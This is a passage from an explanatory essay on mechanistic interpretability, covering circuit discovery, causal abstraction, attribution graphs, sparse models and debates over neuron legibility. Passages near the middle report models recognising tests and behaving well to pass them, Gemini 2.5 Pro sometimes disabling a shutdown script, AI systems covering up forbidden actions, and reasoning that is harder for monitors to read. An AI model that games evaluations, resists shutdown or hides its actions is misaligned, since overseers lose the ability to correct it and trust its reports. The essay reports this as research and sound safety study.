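One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the about 32,000 edges in the model, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

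ACDC doesn't always work so well. Conmy and colleagues report that its results are very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts. They also tested it on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC did badly on both when it replaced activations with corrupted ones, but it recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros, which researchers usually warn against.

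The circuit ACDC finds can also depend on the order in which it tests edges. Suppose two edges in the ferry model carry the same storm signal, and either is enough to produce the behaviour. ACDC will remove whichever it tests first, because the other still carries the signal, and then keep the second. Such redundancy is one reason several circuits can fit the same behaviour.

The more recent *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) trains adjustable masks for all the edges together, instead of going through the edges one at a time, and then rounds each mask to 0 or 1. On a model with 13 billion parameters, about 100 times the usual size for automated discovery, it found circuits that used only 0.04% of the edges and matched the model's performance on a task in two settings.

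These methods show which parts of a network are connected in a circuit, but not what each part does. Conmy and colleagues leave that to researchers, who then face the same difficulties as when they name units from examples.

### Starting from an algorithm

Méloux and colleagues call the approach described so far "where-then-what", because researchers find a circuit and then interpret it. In the alternative, "what-then-where", researchers write down an algorithm that could produce the behaviour and then search for where the network carries it out. The algorithm's variables already have meanings, so a successful search also shows what the activations stand for. But somebody has to think of the right algorithm first, as with concepts that people choose in advance.

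*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) bases a version of this approach on the theory of causal abstraction, which describes when a simple model of a system is true to a more detailed one. This version requires a map from activations to the values of the algorithm's variables. An algorithm for the ferry model might have the variable "waves above the ship's limit", and the map might give it the value "yes" whenever the sum of neurons 12 and 40 is above 5. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect as making the matching change to the activations.

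Researchers use interchange interventions to test whether a network performs a hypothesised computation. These are a form of patching in which researchers predict the result beforehand. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the result at a location L, and then adds z.

1. Choose a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6).
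2. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give the variable x + y its value from the source input, which is 9. The algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on the source input and save the activations at L.
4. Run the network on the base input with the saved activations at L. If the hypothesis is right, it will also output 12.

An output of 12 would rule out only some alternatives. The table lists the expected outputs if L stores something else, for this source input and a second one.

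| What L stores | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |

The first source input can't separate the three partial sums, because each of its numbers is exactly 3 more than the base number. The second can. In principle, the hypothesis has to pass for every pair of inputs, but researchers usually have to make do with a sample. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy:

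accuracy = (pairs for which network and algorithm give the same output after the swap) / (all pairs tested)

A network can give all the right answers and still score below 100% on this measure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that takes two true-or-false inputs and is correct on all four combinations. Swapping each of the algorithm's two inner variables for each of the 16 ordered pairs of these combinations gives 32 interventions. The network and the algorithm disagreed on six of them, so the accuracy was 81.25%.

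Geiger and colleagues' main argument for the method is that, unlike a probe, it rules out information the network doesn't use. If swapping the activations at L never carries z over to the output, then on their account L doesn't represent z, even if a probe can read z there.

They applied the method to two networks that judge how pairs of sentences are related, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", which contradict each other. The first network, based on the language model BERT, was right 88% of the time, and the second, which had an older design, was right 46% of the time. The candidate algorithm compares matching phrases and combines the results step by step. Swaps showed that the BERT network partly followed this structure, while the other didn't follow it at all.

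### Partial matches

A variable may not be stored in a convenient set of neurons. Distributed alignment search therefore looks for a direction, or a group of directions, to swap. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes this as changing to new coordinates, swapping there, and changing back. The search adjusts the coordinates until the swaps have the effects expected from the algorithm. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied this approach to Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions.

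In practice, most circuit explanations are only partly accurate. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10, and tested candidate explanations at each of its 12 layers. The three numbers were still separate up to layer 4, and only their total was left by layer 11. Between these layers, x + y matched the network better than the other partial sums, but no candidate that included an intermediate step was fully accurate.

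Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the model must represent different quantities for different inputs. They proposed explaining it with several algorithms, each applied only to the inputs it fits, and leaving the remaining inputs unexplained. This creates a trade-off between an explanation's strength, which is the number of inputs it covers, and its accuracy on those inputs. The extreme case is the hypothesis that a layer stores everything needed for the total, which was perfectly accurate at every layer but does not explain how the model adds.

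Méloux and colleagues found several algorithms with perfect scores on the same small network, so a perfect score for a more interesting algorithm wouldn't show that it is the only one.

### Attribution graphs

Attention heads and neurons often take part in many unrelated behaviours. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) builds circuits out of features instead. Its attribution graphs show how features combine to produce one output token for one prompt.

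The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it reads, while a transcoder predicts what the MLP blocks will output. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. If a^k is the list of feature strengths at layer k, and W^(k→m) holds the directions that those features write at layer m, the predicted MLP output at layer m is

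ŷ^m = W^(1→m) a^1 + W^(2→m) a^2 + … + W^(m→m) a^m

Substituting these predictions for the real MLP outputs gives a replacement model, which only roughly matches the original. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement had 10 million features, and its top next-token prediction matched the original's in 50% of test cases. The test cases excluded tokens that were very easy to predict.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore make two changes for each prompt they study. They add back the difference between the real and the predicted MLP outputs, and they fix each head's attention at the shares it had in the original model. The output is now exactly right, and every feature's input is a plain sum of contributions:

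contribution of feature s to feature t = strength of s × weight from s to t

In an invented example, a "cancelled" feature in the ferry model receives 2 × 1.5 = 3 from "storm" and 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 from "evening". It also receives 0.6 from an error node, which represents the part of the MLP outputs that the transcoder did not predict. The total is 4, so 15% of the input comes from a source that nobody can interpret or trace. The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%.

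For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed several parallel paths. One handled the last digits, with a feature for adding a 6 and a 9 leading to features for sums ending in 5. Others estimated the rough size of the total. Together, the paths gave 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model output 98, as if it had kept the rough size and added 9 to itself for the last digit. But when they suppressed the features for 9, it output 91, although the same reasoning would give 92.

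### How closely the replacement follows the model

The error terms force the output to match the original model's, so a matching output is not evidence that the graph shows the original mechanism. That evidence has to come from interventions on the original model. In one such test, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. In another, a disturbance had similar effects in the original and replacement models one layer later, but the effects differed more with each further layer. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their graphs may be accurate at a coarse level but have a lot of room for improvement.

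Cross-layer transcoders can also hide steps. With transcoders that write to only one layer, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produced a path of seven features, all for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but hides a loop in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other. If the original model has such a loop, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model works.

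Error nodes sometimes far outnumber the other nodes. When a user asked for malware using scrambled spelling, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the trigger for the refusal could not be traced.

### Adding attention

An attribution graph that holds attention patterns fixed leaves out why a head attends where it does, which is often the interesting part. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model picked out that word.

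Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap by splitting up the attention score, the number that determines a token's share of a head's attention. If qᵢ is the strength of feature i at the token where the head is working, and kⱼ is the strength of feature j at an earlier token, then

attention score = sum over all pairs (i, j) of qᵢ × kⱼ × mᵢⱼ, plus constant and error terms

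where mᵢⱼ depends only on the head's weights and the two features' directions. In the Aunt Sally example, important heads responded to a feature on "Sally" for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues turned this feature down in those heads' scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts.

The extension has its own limitations. Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so contributions that pass through an MLP block are no longer plain sums and may hold only for the prompt being studied. Tokens also compete for a head's attention, and the method doesn't automatically identify why some receive less. Another group, OpenMOSS, replaces the attention heads with interpretable parts too. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public tool that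 draws such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model.

### Networks with few connections

All these methods try to untangle a network after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained networks to be less tangled. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few input and output connections. The aim was to make the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

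The OpenAI researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well when the activity in the rest of the model was fixed at its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well overall.

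The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP block, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines the closing mark.

Another circuit tracks whether a list is inside another list, because the model must then write two closing brackets instead of one. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but the same two in 40 tokens give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a low circuit error,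 because the prediction went beyond the prompts used to find the circuit and most people wouldn't have guessed the failure.

Sparse weights reduce ambiguity but don't remove it. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 edges, and the circuit uses only 9 of them, so the same components are available for other tasks. Only some of the nodes kept exactly the same meaning across the whole training data. Lin and colleagues show a neuron that is strongly positive for the Python keyword "for" and strongly negative for the function "sorted". Even so, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models.

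However, the networks people use are not sparse in this way. Gao and colleagues describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. For a given size, more zero weights make a model easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. They report early results with "bridges", which translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing ordinary one. An explanation obtained this way would again depend on how well the sparse model matches the original.

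### Who names the parts

Unlike probes and lists of features, circuits explain how a behaviour comes about in a way that can be tested directly and found wrong. So far, researchers have found such explanations mainly for narrow behaviours, such as choosing between two names, and for single prompts. They have also had to approximate, by ablating the rest of the network, fixing its attention or replacing its MLP blocks.

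People still name most of the parts. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit, even though they chose circuits that looked simple. With attribution graphs, much of the work is grouping features. When the 18-layer model had to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features were active on "Digital", each for different spellings and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues treated them as one unit because only the initial D mattered for the acronym. The right grouping might be different for another prompt. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) made the graphs available for public models with up to 14 billion parameters in *circuit-tracer*, but users still label and group the features themselves.

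An intervention can show that a group of features has the predicted effect without showing that the group is labelled correctly. In the work on addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 for a feature for any sum ending in 5. They could correct this because they could check every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They expect such errors to be much harder to avoid for features related to refusing requests, where there is no comparable table of cases to check.

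## Judging explanations by what they are good for

A wrong label doesn't always matter. Suppose a researcher calls the sum of neurons 12 and 40 "storm", although it stands for the height of the waves. As long as storms and high waves occur together, the researcher can still use the sum to predict the ferry model's replies, change them, or pick out cancellations that staff should check. Some philosophers and researchers conclude that an explanation of a network doesn't have to be the only correct one if it helps people predict behaviour, control it or find faults.

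### Explanations as answers to questions

Bas van Fraassen, the philosopher behind the "bad lot" argument, developed this idea philosophically in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, which is incomplete until we know which alternatives the asker has in mind and what kind of reason would count. Suppose someone asks why the ferry model replied that the evening sailing is cancelled. The word "tonight" in the message might explain why it named the evening sailing rather than the morning one, while the height of the waves might explain why it wrote "cancelled" rather than "delayed". Neither is *the* explanation of the reply. Patching results similarly depend on the chosen contrast.

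Van Fraassen also held that accepting a scientific theory only requires believing that it is right about what people can observe. A physicist can use electrons to make predictions without believing that they exist. Similarly, a researcher could use a "storm" feature without believing that the network has one. The comparison is imperfect because a network's numbers, unlike electrons, can be inspected, although their meanings can't.

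Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to divide up a network. Their doubts rest on a similar position, explanatory pluralism, which holds that science often needs several models of the same thing, none of which reduces to the others. They recommend judging a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well it matches the network's "real" structure. A division that leads to wrong predictions about interventions fails this standard, however helpful people find it.

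### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now works directly on problems it considers important for making artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) turn out well.

One reason was that models had become more interesting to study, as they showed hints of scheming and tended to notice when they were being tested. Another was disappointment with the ambitious programme. Sparse autoencoders had persistent errors, backup components made interventions hard to interpret, and most methods worked poorly on long written reasoning and on models that use tools. The team had still obtained useful results with what it describes as a highly incomplete understanding of the models.

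The team also thought it had been measuring the wrong thing. It spent much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders rebuild activations at a given sparsity, but it was unclear what a smaller, nonzero error implied about the method. The team learned more by testing a prediction that a probe built from a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data. That prediction turned out to be mostly false. The team still values autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to look for, but it recommends building a dedicated dataset when researchers already know what they want to study.

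Google DeepMind therefore asks researchers to choose a "North Star", the real goal, and a "proxy task", a test on today's models that tracks progress towards it. In its main example, the broader aim is to evaluate how well future models behave. The North Star is to stop models from acting differently when they are tested, and the proxy task is to suppress this behaviour in a current model that shows it.

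Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for test awareness in the model's activations. When they subtracted this direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

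The researchers did not have to work out exactly what the direction stood for, but they still needed to know whether it had roughly the meaning they gave it. As they point out, it is hard to verify that such a change comes from the model no longer recognising the test rather than from a side effect of the intervention. If subtracting random directions of the same length also produced 8%, they could conclude little from that figure about how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

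The team also advises trying the simplest methods first, even if they don't look inside the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems. The researchers told it that asking for the next problem would cause it to be shut down before it finished the series, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When the researchers added that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

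The team concluded that the model had merely been confused, but a model that preferred to keep running and yielded only to a firm enough order would have behaved the same way. The written reasoning favours confusion, though the effect of changing the prompt is better evidence of how to get the model to comply than of whether it had that preference.

### Anthropic's priorities

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studies of model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

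Lindsey gives several reasons:

- Anthropic needs interpretability now, to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it as it happens and anticipate how training will affect it.
- Reading what models write may become a less reliable way to monitor them. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
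- AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so the company needs to investigate such incidents and explain their causes to the public.

Anthropic has measured success on several tasks, one of which is auditing a model that researchers misaligned on purpose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents did better on this audit when they had text readings of the model's activations.

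The two teams work somewhat differently. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. Choosing research for its usefulness doesn't commit anyone to van Fraassen's view of explanation, because some of the most practical work needs explanations that are true. For example, an investigation of an incident often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and an account that reassured the public but got this wrong would fail.

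### The realist view

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain explanations for researchers to extract. A network that does well on unfamiliar inputs must have picked up regularities in its training data. On their view, the internal structure that captures these regularities is an implicit explanation of the network's outputs. They call the ideal statement of this explanation the "ur-explanation".

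This makes it possible to separate two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. An explanation of the ferry model could therefore predict every reply and still get the intermediate steps wrong. Circuit error can't detect this, because it compares only outputs.

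They define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations that meet four conditions:

- *Model-level*: the explanation is about the network, not the larger system of tools and sampling rules around it.
- *Ontic*: it refers to things that really exist in the network. An explanation that the aether pushed a pen off a desk fails this condition, although it does describe a cause.
- *Causal-mechanistic*: it goes from cause to effect step by step. "All metals expand when heated" is a law, whereas an account of a rod's atoms vibrating more and moving further apart describes a mechanism.
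- *Falsifiable*: it makes predictions that a test could show to be wrong.

By this definition, Chalmers's propositional interpretability and work based on chosen concepts are not mechanistic, because they don't trace the causal steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that such work may still be valuable.

"The sum of neurons 12 and 40 has something to do with the weather" rules out very little, so it is barely falsifiable. "Setting the sum to its value for calm water will make the model reply that the ferry will sail" could easily fail. But a researcher can rescue almost any explanation from a failed prediction by adding an exception. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, therefore borrow a further requirement from the physicist David Deutsch, that a good explanation should be hard to vary. They score an explanation E by

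log P(data | E) − k(E)

P(data | E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data, and k(E) is the explanation's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises this score. If both terms are in bits, an exception that adds 20 bits of complexity raises the score only if it makes the data more than 2²⁰ (about a million) times as probable. An exception for one odd message will rarely do that. An equally complex exception that doubles the probability of each of 100 independent replies gains 100 bits, far more than the 20 bits subtracted for its complexity.

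Being hard to vary is one of several "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Others include simplicity, accounting for many observations with the same parts, and fruitfulness, which is success on data the researchers didn't have when they devised the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count usefulness on practical tasks as a kind of fruitfulness. They therefore value practical success as the pragmatists do, but as evidence that an explanation is true.

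They also use the virtues to compare methods. Circuits do well on causes and falsifiability but poorly on unification, because researchers usually study them one at a time. Autoencoder features may be too easy to vary, since researchers can enlarge the dictionary or allow more active features without clear justification.

In their view, the most promising approach is compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to prove that its accuracy on a task is at least a certain level. Running the network on every possible input would give the exact accuracy but require a huge amount of computation. A faithful explanation lets the proof skip much of this work and still guarantee high accuracy. At the time, nobody knew how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

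### Does success show that an explanation is true?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science to argue that researchers can find the ur-explanation. The original argument is that the success of science would be a miracle if its best theories weren't roughly true. In their version, if an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions on those activations have the expected effects, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation didn't roughly match the network's own computation. They also hold that the ur-explanation is unique.

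Van Fraassen answered the original argument by saying that the success of current theories is no surprise, because scientists discard the ones that fail. Researchers discard failed explanations of networks too. This selection explains why the surviving explanations fit past tests, but it explains less well why they would pass new ones, so the original argument still has some force. The argument gives much weaker support to the claim that an explanation is unique, because several algorithms can score perfectly on the same network, as Méloux and colleagues found.

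The realists also concede that the best explanation depends on who wants it and why. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree with Dmitry Vaintrob that one can interpret a network only at a chosen level of precision. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly may need much less detail than someone who has to guarantee that it is safe. The realists therefore share much with the pluralists, but they still think the network determines whether an explanation is faithful at the chosen level.

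### Two explanations that part on new inputs

Suppose two researchers use the company's archive of 1,000 messages to test whether the ferry model responds to storm words or estimates wave height, the two explanations given earlier.

| Message | Number in archive | Predicted reply from storm words | Predicted reply from wave height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm, high waves | 300 | Cancelled | Cancelled |
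| Fine weather, flat water | 700 | Sailing | Sailing |
| Storm, sheltered harbour | 0 | Cancelled | Sailing |
| Fine weather, high swell | 0 | Sailing | Cancelled |

The explanations make the same prediction for every message in the archive, so if one gets 980 replies right, so does the other. We might prefer the storm-word explanation because it's simpler, since it doesn't need an estimate of the waves. But suppose the model uses wave height, and the company opens new routes where half of the messages are of the last two types. The storm-word explanation will be wrong about that half, so its accuracy will fall from 98% to about 49%.

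A pragmatist can reply that the new messages should have been in the test from the start. If the purpose was to predict replies on any route the company might serve, the archive was a poor proxy. Google DeepMind advises researchers to keep asking what would happen on a different distribution of inputs, and warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". A few invented messages about sheltered harbours would have separated the two explanations.

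This is a good reply when somebody can think of the right inputs and try them. Here, comparing two possible mechanisms suggested the extra messages, and a researcher with only a record of successful predictions might not have thought of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that there are too many possible inputs for a purely behavioural explanation to cover them all, so it has to leave some out or group them coarsely. Some of the most important cases, such as the behaviour of future models, also can't be observed in advance.

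A realist can also look for evidence in the messages already in the archive. If the model estimates wave height, some activation should rise with the waves from one storm message to the next, and changing that activation should change the reply. A pragmatist can accept this as one more test, although researchers disagree about how much a successful intervention reveals about meaning. If two explanations made the same predictions for every possible input and intervention, the pragmatist would lose nothing by not choosing between them.

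### The price of judging by use

The pragmatic approach lets researchers make progress on urgent problems before anyone has settled what a network's units mean. But their conclusions apply only to the tasks they tested, unless they have another reason to generalise. For example, the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't show that subtracting a similar direction will work on a later model, which might recognise tests differently. Auditors who get conflicting but equally useful explanations of the same model would also need some other way to choose between them.

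The standard also affects which research gets done. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that work will survive by beating simpler methods on a benchmark, not by producing understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. The Google DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but expects the field to do too much of this because many researchers enjoy it most. It also argues that a proxy task can test understanding, for example by asking researchers to discover a goal that others have hidden in a model.

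## Does a network have one right set of units?

People who judge explanations by use can divide a network into whatever parts suit the task, but realists need something in the network itself to make one division better than the others. Neurons are the obvious candidate, but many researchers looked elsewhere, partly because of a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made it the best-known polysemantic neuron, and researchers often cited it as evidence of superposition. If a network stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons, people have to separate the concepts before they can read them, and sparse autoencoders are designed to do this.

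Cammarata, who co-wrote the paper and works at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew this interpretation in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that superposition was the wrong explanation and that a network's own neurons and circuits are already legible.

### The cat and car neuron

Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape shared by cat faces and the fronts of cars. The old interpretation relied on feature visualisation, in which an algorithm adjusts a picture until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, this method was biased because the training pictures included so many cats and dogs that the algorithm tended to add whiskers and fur, even if the neuron had little to do with animals.

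Cammarata's team kept the algorithm closer to how real pictures activate the neuron and looked at what suppresses it. Fox faces, flames and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat activated it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it. Flames and spray are evidence for the new label because they fit "V shape" but not "cat or car". If cat faces still activated the neuron from an angle that hid the V, though, "V shape" would be only part of the answer.

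Olah and colleagues also described a circuit where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network uses that combination. Leiphone adds that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera and feed circuits for both cars and dogs. Cammarata's report seems a stronger argument than the new label for the V neuron, because storing a feature in superposition is useful only if some later part of the network recovers it.

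### Retraining InceptionV1

The last layer of InceptionV1 seemed full of arbitrary mixtures like the cat and car neuron, with almost no neurons people could easily interpret. Cammarata says the architecture made the later layers overflow, and weak tools made them look harder to interpret than they were. He retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, without changing its size or training data. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret.

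Leiphone describes this figure as the share of neurons for which the team could find a fairly clear explanation using the improved pictures. This is a looser standard than showing that the explanation predicts when the neuron is active. Huang and colleagues tested neurons in GPT-2 XL and found that the difference can be large.

Cammarata also trained versions of the model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. Leiphone reports a more extreme test, in which Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. All ten neurons were interpretable, and one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

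This fits Cammarata's view that a network with less capacity uses broader concepts instead of packing unrelated ones together, but shrinking a layer that represents rarer things would be a stronger test for superposition. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, features overlapped only when they were rarely active, and curves appear in most photographs.

Evidence also conflicts on whether autoencoders improve on the neurons of InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that autoencoders can split some polysemantic neurons into clearer features. Leiphone reports that in Cammarata's tests, autoencoder features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. Both results may be right for the neurons studied, but only a shared measure of clarity could show which is typical.

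### One job or several

Neurons in current language models can have positive or negative activations, so Cammarata counts each neuron as having two poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand the other 2–4%. Older estimates were far lower. In 2023, Anthropic researchers gave the median neuron in a small one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and the work on GPT-2 XL counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

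Cammarata warns that the new percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation the researcher includes. For example, one neuron activates strongly for Donald Trump and weakly for related things such as MAGA hats and people connected with him. A poor tool can also make a neuron's jobs look less related than they are. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated jobs, but it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool didn't reveal this because it covered only the text before the neuron became active.

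He attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new functions from its existing ones during training. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last patterns look unrelated, but each step builds on the previous one. Under superposition, by contrast, concepts could share a neuron simply because they don't interfere with each other.

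Testing the difference requires a baseline, because people can link almost any two concepts through several steps. Researchers could mix pairs of jobs done by the same neuron with pairs taken from different neurons, and ask judges who don't know which is which to rate how closely each pair is related. If judges found convincing links for 90% of the same-neuron pairs and 80% of the others, a convincing link would be weak evidence that a neuron's jobs are related. Watching the same neuron at several points in training, as Cammarata does, gives better evidence because it can show the intermediate step.

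Even if the neuron's history is well documented, someone who used its activation to find "iy" in a text would get false positives from "do it yourself". So the two sides can agree about what activates a neuron and disagree about whether it represents one thing. That disagreement is partly about words, but they also disagree substantively about whether researchers can expect to understand a neuron by studying it directly.

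### The critics

*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the reactions that MIT Technology Review gathered. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and doesn't think it makes the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' internals, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture much. Cammarata has acknowledged that some people took his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

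Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has talked with Goodfire about acquiring it or forming a partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% estimate different things. A researcher could have a good label for nearly every neuron in the ferry model and still not know how the neurons combine to produce a reply. Potts's complaint was fair for an informal essay, but Goodfire has since published a more systematic study.

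### How many neurons matter

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that strong activations account for most of the experts' effect on the model's predictions, and that people can describe these activations most precisely.

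They then had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, and tested them in three ways:

- A language model that saw only the description judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that they considered repairable.
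- The agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These tests are much better than asking whether an explanation sounds clear. But the 95% is weaker evidence than it looks, because random text is easy to rule out. If a neuron is active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", a judge who thinks it covers every day of the week will still score well, since most random passages mention neither. The repair test is harder to pass with a vague description, but it only covers strong activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

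*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a reply by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai, tests whether the sparsity result holds beyond a single model. It measures how many neurons per token each of 23 open models, ranging from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, must keep to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. As models grow, the share of neurons needed falls, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family, but the number needed rises.

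| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
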